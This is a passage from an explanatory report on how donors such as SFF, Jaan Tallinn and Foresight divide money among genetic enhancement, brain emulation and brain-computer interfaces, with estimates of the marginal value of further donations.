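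The value of the next dollar given to genetics depends heavily on SFF's choices. Suppose that returns follow the square root of spending and that Ovelle's $667,000 was the only relevant money before the round. If SFF then gives genetics $3 million, the next dollar does about 43% as much good as it would have done before the round. If SFF gives only $1 million, the figure is about 63%. New grants could also make the next dollar more valuable, by creating laboratories that are ready to use more money. Either way, a donor who can wait a few weeks for the results should do so, since such a short delay does little harm even in a slow programme.

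SFF published lists of further funding opportunities after its 2024 and 2025 main rounds. If it publishes a similar list with the enhancement results, donors could see which projects narrowly missed out. Tallinn may also make some grants as pledges to match what other people give. In 2025 the matching rates ran from 25 cents to $3 for each outside dollar. At one to one, a project receives $200,000 when a donor gives $100,000. The true benefit is smaller if Tallinn would have spent any unclaimed money on something equally good.

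The choice is different for emulation. Foresight already makes the small early grants, so another small donor would mostly extend its programme. Larger sums could pay for brain mapping, but part of the benefit of any better tools would go to the companies and institutes that map brains for science. Knowing how much others have given isn't enough to tell whether the next dollar for emulation does any good, because that depends on spillover.

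### Concentration, hedging or separate interests

Some money goes to each route, so the field looks diversified, but that can happen without any donor trying to hedge. Kennedy and the other small donors chose a genetics project, Foresight mostly chose brain technologies, and companies chose work they expected patients, parents or investors to pay for.

Foresight's history has influenced its choices considerably. It began in 1986 as an organisation for molecular nanotechnology and has long supported longevity research and cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them. Emulation fits those interests because it also needs methods for preserving brains. Foresight's arguments about AI may be sincere, but an organisation with a different past might have made the same arguments and chosen genetic enhancement.

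Tallinn comes closest to hedging. Most of his grants go to work on AI risk, but he has now reserved about a tenth of a year's budget for making people more capable. Enhancement might help if AI safety work fails to control AGI but AGI is slow to arrive. However, SFF presents the new round as a way to explore neglected causes, not as insurance against its other grants failing. The round also includes climate change and animal welfare, which supports that explanation.

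How the enhancement round divides money between the routes will depend on whom SFF chose as Recommenders and which researchers applied. If genetics gets most of the money, several Recommenders may have independently found it best, or one enthusiastic Recommender may have found good applicants while the emulation researchers applied to Foresight. A donor should read the Recommenders' reasons, where they publish them, before treating the percentages as advice.

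Current funding therefore mostly reflects separate interests, with some concentration by individual donors and perhaps a small hedge by Tallinn. The current split is a poor guide to the best way to divide new money. Interfaces receive by far the largest share because they can be sold as medical devices, a reason that would hold even if they had no chance of making anyone more intelligent.
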